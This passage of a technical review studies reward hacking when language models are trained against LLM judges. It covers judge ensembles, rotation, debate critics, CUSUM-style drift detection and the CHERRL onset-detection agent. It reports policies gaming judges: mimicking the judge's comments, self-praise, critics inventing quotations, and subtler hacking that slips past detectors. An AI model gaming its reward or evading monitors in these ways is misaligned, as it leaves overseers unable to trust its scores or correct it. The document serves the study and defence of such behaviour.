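A small average error can still do harm, because optimisation picks out the responses whose scores are most inflated. Suppose a policy writes $K$ responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest average score. If large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution, the chance that a particular response is overrated by more than $t$ is at most $e^{-t^2/2v}$, where $v=\sigma^2/J_{\text{eff}}$. The chance that any of the $K$ is overrated by that much is at most $K$ times as large, and it becomes small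 only when $t^2$ exceeds $2v\log K$. Afrin and Shihab use a related argument to show that, leaving aside any error common to every response to the prompt,

$$\text{expected overrating of the chosen response}\le\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2\log K}{J_{\text{eff}}}} .$$

The chosen response's true quality falls short of the best response's by at most twice this amount on average.

The bound grows slowly because it depends on the square root of the logarithm of the number of responses. For one judge, it is $2.0\sigma$ with 8 responses and $2.9\sigma$ with 64. Using five judges with a correlation of 0.6 lowers these figures to $1.7\sigma$ and $2.4\sigma$.

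In the formula, the bound stays the same if $\log K$ rises in proportion to $J_{\text{eff}}$, so searching $K^{J_{\text{eff}}}$ responses with an ensemble has the same bound as searching $K$ with one judge. For example, the bound for one judge and 100 responses is the same as for five judges with unrelated errors and $100^5$, or ten billion, responses. If the judges' errors have a correlation of 0.6, the equivalent number for five judges is only about 870.

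Reinforcement learning is harder to analyse than a single search. Each group of responses comes from a policy that earlier rewards have already changed, so the judges' errors may no longer average zero. If the policy has learned to open every answer with a bulleted summary that all the judges overrate, inflated scores become normal rather than rare. Afrin and Shihab extend their bound to searches that react to earlier scores, provided the errors still average zero whatever has happened so far. They acknowledge that this condition can fail while the policy is training.

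### Agreement between judges

Agreement among judges does not guarantee that a score is correct. If all five judges give response D a reward of 1.00, D may deserve 1.00, or it may deserve 0.50 and all five may have made the same mistake. The scores are identical in both cases, so no calculation that uses only the scores can distinguish them.

Afrin and Shihab separate each judge's error into a part $c$ that all the judges share and a part $u_j$ that belongs to judge $j$ alone. If these parts are independent,

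$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar e)=\operatorname{Var}(c)+\frac{\operatorname{Var}(u_j)}{J},\qquad \mathbb E[\text{disagreement}]=\frac{J-1}{J}\operatorname{Var}(u_j),$$

where disagreement is the variance of the judges' scores for one response. The shared part does not appear in the second formula at all.

Suppose each of five judges has a total error variance of 1. If the judges share none of it, their expected disagreement is 0.80 and their average score has an error variance of 0.20. If they share 0.6 of it, disagreement drops to 0.32 but the average's error variance rises to 0.68, so the panel that agrees more is less reliable. Penalising disagreement, as Coste and colleagues did, can therefore make a policy less likely to exploit one faulty judge, but it does not protect against a fault that all the judges share.

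Finding a shared error requires evidence from outside the panel, such as a stronger judge or a check against known answers. But a single outside reference has its own errors. If it underrates a response, every judge appears to overrate that response by the same amount. Random noise in the reference with variance $\tau^2$ therefore adds $\tau^2$ to the estimated error of the average and cannot be distinguished from an error that the judges share.

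A second reference can remove this distortion. If the two references have errors $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$, the panel's apparent errors are $\bar e-\eta_1$ and $\bar e-\eta_2$. If the references' errors are unrelated to each other and to the panel's, the covariance of the apparent errors is $\operatorname{Var}(\bar e)$, because only $\bar e$ appears in both. In a simulation where the true variance was 0.625, one noisy reference gave an estimate of 1.626, while two gave 0.623.

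The method depends on the references being independent. Two language models with similar training may both share the panel's preference for long answers, which would make the covariance wrong as well. Afrin and Shihab recommend references that work in different ways, such as an exact answer check and a separate judge. For medical advice, the references might be a physician's assessment and a strong model's.

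### Tests on real reward models

Afrin and Shihab tested panels drawn from five reward models in three families. The panels scored responses from two small language models, with a sixth reward model as the reference. A panel of four was equivalent to about 1.5 independent judges, which implies a correlation between errors of a little over 0.5. Noise in the reference would make the errors look more correlated than they are, so the true number of equivalent judges may be higher.

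With 32 responses to choose from, using four judges instead of one reduced the overrating of the chosen response from 1.19 to 0.80 for one language model and from 1.27 to 0.69 for the other, on a standardised scale. The shortfall in quality fell much less, from 1.80 to 1.62 and from 1.72 to 1.45 respectively. The four-judge panel also included different reward models, so its advantage may partly come from which models were used rather than how many.

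A second test avoided this problem by trying every possible panel drawn from the five reward models on school mathematics problems, where the correct answers are known. A small model wrote 32 responses to each of 120 problems. The panel of all five judges picked a correct response 2.8 percentage points more often than a single judge did on average, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8 points.

The plain average of all five judges still picked a correct response on only 10% of the problems, although about 37% had at least one. Taking the lowest score, penalising disagreement and weighting the judges by the covariance of their errors each reached 10.8%, which is one more problem out of 120. No rule was reliably better than the plain average. Only about 3% of the language model's attempts were correct, which made correct responses unusually hard to find, and the ranking of these rules could change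 with a better model.

Good references were hard to find. Scores from two reward models of different families had a correlation of 0.42 for mathematics and −0.21 for open-ended requests. Afrin and Shihab also derived a way to certify an upper limit on a panel's error from data, but with 80 pairs of responses the limit was too loose to be useful. They estimate that a useful limit would require about 100,000 pairs.

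### Judges that take turns

No published experiment seems to have compared training a policy with reinforcement learning against a rotating set of LLM judges to training it against the same judges scoring together.

In the closest comparison, *LASeR*, Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2024) trained language models on pairs of their own responses, ranked by reward models. The training method, direct preference optimisation, raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the other. The researchers tried several ways of using four reward models, each with 7 billion parameters. The table shows average accuracy on three reasoning tests with known answers.

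| How the reward models were used | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---:|---:|
| A single one, mean of four separate runs | 73.6 | 58.2 |
| The one ranked best on a public benchmark | 74.9 | 59.3 |
| One drawn at random for each batch | 74.7 | 58.3 |
| One at a time in a fixed order | 75.0 | 58.8 |
| Average of all four scores | 73.6 | 57.2 |
| Pairs on which the four agreed most | 75.4 | 59.1 |
| One chosen for each batch by a learning algorithm | 76.3 | 60.7 |

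Both forms of rotation beat averaging by between 1.1 and 1.6 points, but they took longer to converge, so Nguyen and colleagues ran them for 25 rounds instead of 10. Averaging was also at a disadvantage because the reward models' scores were on different scales, and a model with widely spread scores can dominate an average. Relying on the pairs that the four models agreed on avoids this problem, and it did slightly better than either form of rotation. Judges that score from 0 to 1 on the same rubric would differ less in scale.

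The last row shows Nguyen and colleagues' method. For each batch of prompts, an algorithm picks the reward model with the lowest predicted training loss, and it sometimes tries others to improve its estimates. A low loss means that the policy can easily learn that reward model's preferences. Those preferences were useful in these tests, but a consistent preference for lists would also be easy to learn. The method could then keep choosing the reward model whose flaw is easiest to exploit, much as an adaptive test without exposure control keeps choosing the same items.

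On open-ended requests, GPT-4o preferred the proposed method's responses to those from random rotation 78% of the time, from the fixed order 71% and from averaging 73%. These results give no clear sign that rotation is better than averaging. Nguyen and colleagues measured the quality of the final responses, not how far the reward models overrated them, so their results don't show whether rotation reduces reward hacking.

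In theory, rapid rotation should behave much like averaging the judges' rewards. As with random masks on a fixed rubric, drawing one judge at a time leaves the average reward unchanged and adds noise. Suppose one judge in five wrongly credits response D. If the judges take turns, D's advantage is +0.80 on that judge's turn and −0.97 on the other four, for an average of −0.62. If the developer averages the five rewards first, D's advantage is −0.69, so training discourages D under both methods. If four judges are wrong, D's advantage is +0.44 with rotation and +0.46 with averaging, and training encourages D under both.

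The ceiling of $1/r$ therefore applies to rotation too. Each judge's own error counts only on its turns and partly cancels out over a cycle, while the error the judges share counts on every turn. Rotation is attractive mainly because it costs less. As with masks, the same judge should score all the responses in a group.

Slow rotation is riskier. If one judge scores the first thousand steps and another the next thousand, the policy has time to learn a behavior that only the first judge rewards. The second judge would penalize it, but the policy might not recover, as Wolf and colleagues' damaged policies recovered poorly under new reward models.

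### A critic instead of another vote

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) uses a single judge and gives it an opposing argument to read. One copy of the policy, the generator, solves a mathematics problem. Another copy, the critic, reads the solution and writes a short critique. The judge reads both and decides whether the final answer is correct. It does this eight times, and the generator's reward $r$ is the share of verdicts in its favour. The critic's reward is $1-r$, so it gains by persuading the judge that the answer is wrong. The same model is trained in both roles.

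The policy was a Gemini 2.5 Flash model, and the judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not change during training. The problems were like those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. Kenton and colleagues used the correct answers only for measurement, except in a comparison run that rewarded correct answers directly.

They tracked the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient. Write $a$ and $b$ for the numbers of correct and wrong answers that the judge accepts, and $c$ and $d$ for the numbers of correct and wrong answers that it rejects. The coefficient is

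$$\frac{ad-bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}},$$

which is 1 for a perfect judge and about 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Suppose 70 of 100 answers are correct and the judge accepts 65 of those and 10 of the 30 wrong ones. The coefficient is 0.63. If the policy learns to make wrong answers more convincing and the judge accepts 25 of them, the coefficient falls to 0.15, even though 70% of the verdicts are still right.

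Without a critic, the judge's reliability declined steadily while the reward kept rising and accuracy fell from its peak. The policy learned to insert comments that looked like the judge's own, and about 90% of its solutions contained them by 30% of the way through training. The judge's written reasoning shrank from 3,000 words to 500. Averaging eight verdicts did not prevent this, because they all came from the same model and shared its weaknesses.

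With a critic, the judge's reliability stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy held near its peak.

| Training reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---:|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Known correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and known answers. The gain was a modest two points, based on three runs without a critic and four with one. Stable accuracy matters more in practice, because a developer without an answer key cannot tell when to stop training. Some of debate's stability may come from slower learning, because it used a quarter of the learning rate and only half of each batch trained the generator.

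A critic can point to the missing step and give the judge a reason to look again, while another judge with the same blind spot adds nothing. The critic also changes along with the generator. Kenton and colleagues report that critics not trained alongside the generator did no better than having no critic. Asking the judge to choose the better of two solutions made reward hacking faster.

Debate also gives the policy a second way to exploit the judge. In early experiments without a word limit, critiques grew longer and won almost every time because the judge favoured length. Limits of 50 to 150 words restored the balance, though they leave little room to explain a subtle mistake. Even then, the critic learned to quibble about ambiguous wording and almost stopped conceding that a solution was correct, despite its usual instructions to do so.

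The danger was clearer with a weaker judge. When Kenton and colleagues switched off the judge's reasoning and limited the judge to fewer than 50 words, the critic invented quotations and falsely claimed that the generator had misread the problem, and the judge often believed the critic. Letting the generator reply to the critique made the verdicts more reliable and brought accuracy close to what the stronger judge had achieved with a single critique.

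Kenton and colleagues also compared performance on training problems and new ones, first with the full set of problems and then with a fifth of it. Policies trained on known answers lost much of their reward on new problems, especially with the smaller set, while policies trained on the judge's verdicts lost far less. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses are much the same from one problem to the next, while mathematical skills are more specific. If so, a policy could learn from a few problems how to persuade the judge on all the others, and replacing the problems would not prevent this.

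Debate suits mathematics because a critic can point to an error that the judge can then check. It is more a matter of judgement whether ibuprofen advice is clear enough or a safety warning prominent enough, and a persuasive critic could mislead the judge as easily as help it. Kenton and colleagues have not yet tested debate on such questions.

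## Deciding when an item or criterion is worn out

Evaluators can replace test items, criteria or judges on a fixed schedule or when monitoring detects a change. A testing programme might introduce a new item pool every ten days, for example, or retire each item when responses to it change. A schedule removes faulty items that nobody has noticed, but it also discards many that still work. Monitoring keeps working items in use, but it catches a faulty one only after some damage has occurred.

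### Signs of a leaked item

In an adaptive test, most candidates who receive an item have abilities close to its difficulty, so the share who answer it correctly should stay roughly constant. Liu, Han and Li (2019), in *Compromised Item Detection for Computerized Adaptive Testing*, give the expected share as

$$\frac{1+\sqrt{1+8c}}{4},$$

where $c$ is the chance that a very weak candidate guesses correctly. The share is 50% when guessing is impossible and about 65% when $c$ is 0.2. If one candidate in ten then learns the answer in advance, it rises to about 69%. With 100 answers a day, chance alone typically moves the daily share by about five points, so a programme has to combine several days of answers to notice the leak.

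An item can be unexpectedly easy without having leaked. Glas's *Item Parameter Estimation and Item Fit Analysis* mentions other causes, including a changed curriculum, a move from paper to computer, and candidates who try harder in the real test than in the pretest. The candidates may also have become more able, so *Item Quality Control in Educational Testing* (2020) proposes a statistic that adjusts for changes in the population. This adjustment requires other items that still work. If every item leaked to the same extent, the candidates would look more able and no single item would stand out.

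### Adding up small changes

Veerkamp and Glas (2000), in *Detection of Known Items in Adaptive Testing*, adapted a method from industrial quality control, the cumulative sum or CUSUM. The programme re-estimates an item's difficulty from each new batch of candidates and compares it with the pretest estimate. In the simplest version, let $b_0$ be the pretest difficulty, $b_g$ the estimate from batch $g$, and $SE_g$ the standard error of the difference between them. Then

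$$z_g=\frac{b_0-b_g}{SE_g},\qquad S_g=\max(0,\;S_{g-1}+z_g-k),\qquad S_0=0,$$

and the programme flags the item once $S_g$ exceeds a threshold $h$. Subtracting $k$ keeps ordinary fluctuations from adding up. The best choice is half the shift that the programme wants to detect, as Bourazas (2026) explains in *Statistical Process Control*. The sum never falls below zero, so batches in which the item looked unusually hard cannot delay a later alarm. According to Glas, Veerkamp had earlier used $k=0.5$ and $h=5$ successfully.

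Suppose the pretest difficulty is 0.50 and the standard error is 0.10 for every batch.

| Batch | Estimated difficulty | $z_g$ | $S_g$ |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.52 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.38 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.31 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 0.27 | 2.3 | 3.9 |
| 6 | 0.24 | 2.6 | 6.0 |

The sum passes 5 at the sixth batch. No single difference reaches three standard errors, a common limit in quality control, so checking each batch separately against that limit would have missed the change. The change is still small. With a discrimination of 1, a candidate whose ability equals the pretest difficulty now has a 56% chance of answering correctly instead of 50%.

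A poor pretest estimate can cause a false alarm. If the pretest made the item look harder than it is, the item will seem to have become easier in every later batch, and each batch will add the same error to the sum.

Glas extended the method to also cover a loss of discrimination and tested it on a simulated bank of 100 items, with 50-item tests and 1,000 candidates per batch. When 20 of the items became easier by 0.6, the method (with $k=1$ and $h=5$) had flagged 20% of them after one batch, 75% after two and 99% after four. False alarms among the other 80 items rose from 3% to 10%. When the 20 items became easier by only 0.2, the method had flagged 35% of them after four batches.

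### Delays and false alarms

Later methods check for changes more often. In *A Sequential Procedure for Detecting Compromised Items in the Item Pool*, Zhang (2014) compares the most recent answers to an item with earlier ones and repeats the test as new answers arrive. Zhang's simulations show that the procedure can control false alarms with a suitable cutoff. A later version, in *Monitoring Items in Real Time to Enhance CAT Security*, uses item response theory and misses fewer leaks when only a few items, such as five, leak.

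Liu, Han and Li instead fit a curve to an item's whole history, which lets them detect gradual leaks as well as sudden ones. They simulated 30 days of testing in which 500 candidates a day took 40-item tests from a bank of 400. Twenty thieves sat the test in the first four days and memorised ten items each, and knowledge of those items then spread at various speeds.

| Time until half of candidates know the item | Leaked items detected | Average delay | Candidates who know the item by then |
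|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 14 days | 94% | 17.5 days | 58% |
| 7 days | 99.9% | 10.6 days | 65% |
| 2.3 days | 99.9% | 4.7 days | 76% |
| 1 day | 99.6% | 3.0 days | 88% |
| 0.5 days | 98.9% | 5.0 days | 100% |

The method wrongly flagged between 4% and 8% of the sound items, mostly easy ones. When an item leaked faster, the alarm usually came earlier, but more candidates knew the item by then. The method also estimates when the leak began, with an average error of about a day, so the programme can rescore candidates who tested after that point without the suspect items. In the worst case, this left about 22 of a candidate's 40 answers to score.

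Liu and colleagues also tried Zhang's procedure on their simulated leaks. At a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%, it flagged more than 70% of the items that had not leaked. One likely reason is that the 5% applies to each statistical test, and the procedure tests every item many times. A much stricter cutoff lowered the false-alarm rate to between 1.6% and 4.5%. But when leaks began at random times and spread slowly, the stricter version detected only 37% of them, compared with 68% for the new method. Those leaks were a hard case for Zhang's procedure, because Zhang's own simulations had used sudden leaks.

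In real data from a large adaptive test that was already replacing its item pools every ten days, the new method flagged 32 of 2,905 items. For eight of these, the share of wrong answers fell and later recovered. Liu and colleagues suggest that some cheaters wait until they have collected enough leaked items, then take the test before the pool changes. A predictable schedule would make this timing easier.

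The simulations also show why a programme might want both a schedule and monitoring. A ten-day rotation would have withdrawn the slowest-leaking items before the monitor flagged them, but the monitor flagged the fastest-leaking items within three to five days on average.

### When improvement is expected

A criterion becoming easier to satisfy is much weaker evidence of a fault than a test item becoming easier. The average ability of a test's candidates changes slowly, so an item that suddenly becomes easier is suspicious. But a policy in training is supposed to improve, and genuine improvement also makes criteria easier to satisfy. The developer therefore has to compare the training judge with something independent of it, as Mahmoud and colleagues' exploitation rate does, or track a measure that needs no judge, such as their self-internalisation gap.

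A cumulative sum could track such a measure. Suppose that before training, a stronger judge rejects 10% of the credits the training judge gives. Each later check covers 100 credits, so the standard error is about three percentage points. If the stronger judge rejects 14%, 15%, 17% and 18% at four successive checks, the sum with $k=0.5$ is 0.8, 2.0, 3.8 and 6.0, and would raise an alarm at the fourth check.

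To measure how quickly a detector catches reward hacking, its designer needs training runs in which the start of the hacking is known. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* provides an environment for such runs, called CHERRL. One judge scores the response for quality, and a second adds a bonus of 0.5 if the response has a chosen feature, such as self-praise. The experimenters record the two scores separately, so they can see when the policy starts to optimize for the bonus instead of quality. The first judge makes errors, but it has no deliberately added bias.

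They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on instruction-following prompts and on medical ones, with one of four biases in each run. They dated the onset of hacking to the first step at which the average bonus and the share of top-scoring responses with the feature had both passed their thresholds. That step depends on the thresholds chosen, so they tried 12 combinations and used the most common result. Hacking occurred in six of the eight runs.

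| Task | Feature that earned the bonus | Onset (step) | Range across thresholds | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Medicine | Warm tone | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| Medicine | Particular words | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| Instructions | Particular words | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| Instructions | Fixed format | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| Medicine | Self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |

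The odds ratio shows whether the feature was more common in good answers or poor ones during the first 60 steps. If 20% of good answers and 32% of poor ones contain self-praise, the odds are 0.25 and 0.47, and the ratio is 0.53. A ratio near 1 means the feature is about equally common in both.

Features with lower odds ratios took longer to exploit, without exception within each task. The experimenters suggest that training for quality also reinforces a feature that often accompanies good answers and works against one that mostly accompanies poor answers. This pattern is tentative because there were only six runs, and the odds ratio does not measure how common a feature is. The experimenters think that the two runs without hacking involved features that the policy rarely produced, which would fit Lyu and colleagues' results on loophole exposure.

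Once hacking started, it usually spread quickly, with use of the feature rising by at least 40% within 100 steps. Only the fixed format spread slowly, taking about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of responses whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1.0. The model also produced this format on request only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

Detecting a worn-out criterion too late can leave a policy worse than it was before training. The medical policy that learned to praise itself scored 36.1 on HealthBench, compared with 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without the bonus.

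### Finding the onset in a training log

The experimenters also built a detection agent, a language model that uses tools to search a training log. It can see the prompts, responses, rubrics and total scores, but not how much of each score came from the bonus. It compares early responses with late ones to look for a suspicious habit, then measures how common the habit is at several training steps. It then looks more closely at the steps around where the habit became more common to find when it began.

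The best version's dates were off by 20 steps on average. Five of the six were within 16 steps of the reference. The sixth, for the fixed format, was 82 steps late but within the range that the different thresholds gave. Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, was off by 33 steps on average with the same model and by 45 to 70 with three Claude models. A simpler monitor that read the policy's reasoning and answers at 16 evenly spaced steps missed the hacking in three of the six runs, and seeing the scores did not help it.

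These results do not show how quickly the agent would raise an alarm during training, because it read each log after the run had finished, when the hacking was widespread and easy to recognise, and worked backwards. The experiment also gives no false-alarm rate, because the agent examined only runs in which hacking had occurred. Including the two runs without hacking would have given a first indication of that rate.

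The agent sometimes estimated closely when a habit began but misidentified the habit. In the medical run that rewarded a warm tone, its estimate was only seven steps late, but it identified the habit as padding responses with comments about the answer. A developer who relied on that diagnosis might add a criterion against padding and leave the bonus for warm closings in place.

### A replacement budget

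Without a reliable detector, a developer could replace each criterion or judge after a fixed amount of use. Lyu and colleagues' range of 234 to 804 rewards before exploitation set in is a rough guide to that limit. A policy with a steady two rewarded uses per step would reach those totals after 117 and 402 steps.

A generic criterion could easily produce two such uses per step. Suppose each step has 64 prompts with eight responses each, and a fifth of the rubrics contain "well-organized". The judge then applies that criterion to about 102 responses per step. If 2% of them earn the point with an empty bulleted summary, about two rewards per step are undeserved.

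The rate will not stay steady, because each reward makes the pattern more common. If it starts at two uses per step and grows by 1% per step, the total after $t$ steps is

$$\frac{2\,(1.01^t-1)}{0.01},$$

which reaches 234 at about step 78 and 804 at about step 162. This growth is realistic for Lyu and colleagues' main runs, where the first exploited pattern collected rewards at an average of 1.2 to 2.6 times its initial rate. A developer who wanted to replace the criterion at half the lower total, after 117 uses, would have to do so by about step 46.

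These numbers only illustrate the calculation, because counts from mathematics problems with planted patterns may not apply to rubric training. A developer can count how often exploiting a flaw earns reward only after finding the flaw, and would then do better to repair it. For an unknown flaw, both the starting rate and the growth rate are guesses.

Replacing a criterion also does not reset the count the way replacing a test item does, because the policy keeps the habits it learned under the old criterion, whereas no candidate has seen a new item. Suppose a policy earns two rewards per step for a trick, and the developer replaces the criterion after 50 steps, when the total is 100. If the new criterion accepts the trick just as often, the total reaches 234 at step 117, as it would have anyway. If it accepts the trick half as often, the total reaches 234 at step 184. The count stops only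 if the new criterion rejects the trick, and training then discourages the trick whenever other responses in the group score better.

The developer should therefore score some of the policy's current responses with the new criterion before adopting it. This check should cover more than the trick that prompted the change, because the policy may soon exploit another flaw. That happened after Lyu and colleagues blocked the first exploited pattern.

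If the policy has already learned the trick, the developer can resume training from a copy saved before the onset, using the corrected criterion. This is roughly like rescoring a test without its leaked items. Knowing the onset date accurately is useful even if the developer learns it late, because copies saved before then are likely to be free of the trick.

### Keeping the detector out of the reward

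A detector is useful only while its errors do not affect what the policy learns. Lyu and colleagues measured exploitation with a program that had the correct answers, and its verdicts never entered the reward. A developer who monitors rubric training likewise has to keep the stronger judge's verdicts, any audit criteria and the detector's reports out of the reward. A policy can learn what raises its score without seeing how the score is calculated, so keeping the wording of these checks secret is not enough.

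Suppose a judge gives a bonus of 0.5 for self-praise, and a detector catches 90% of open boasts but only 10% of subtle ones. If the developer cancels the bonus whenever the detector reports self-praise, an open boast earns 0.05 on average and a subtle one 0.45, so training favours the subtle kind. If the policy then switches from open boasts to subtle ones, the share of boasts detected falls from 90% to 10%, and the developer would see a large apparent improvement even if the policy boasts as often as before.

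A detector that caught both kinds 90% of the time would remove most of the incentive, so using one in the reward can be worthwhile. But it then becomes part of the judge, and the developer needs another detector to watch for errors in the combined system. CHERRL suggests improving the reward by using the habits its agent finds, but does not test this.

Using an alarm to stop the run, repair the criterion and restart from an earlier copy is safer than putting a penalty on every response, because a few such decisions influence the policy much less. They can still favour hacking that the detector misses. If a developer trains 20 policies and keeps the one with the fewest alarms, that policy may be the best behaved or the one whose hacking is hardest to detect. A final check by a judge not used in training or in choosing between the policies could help to tell which.
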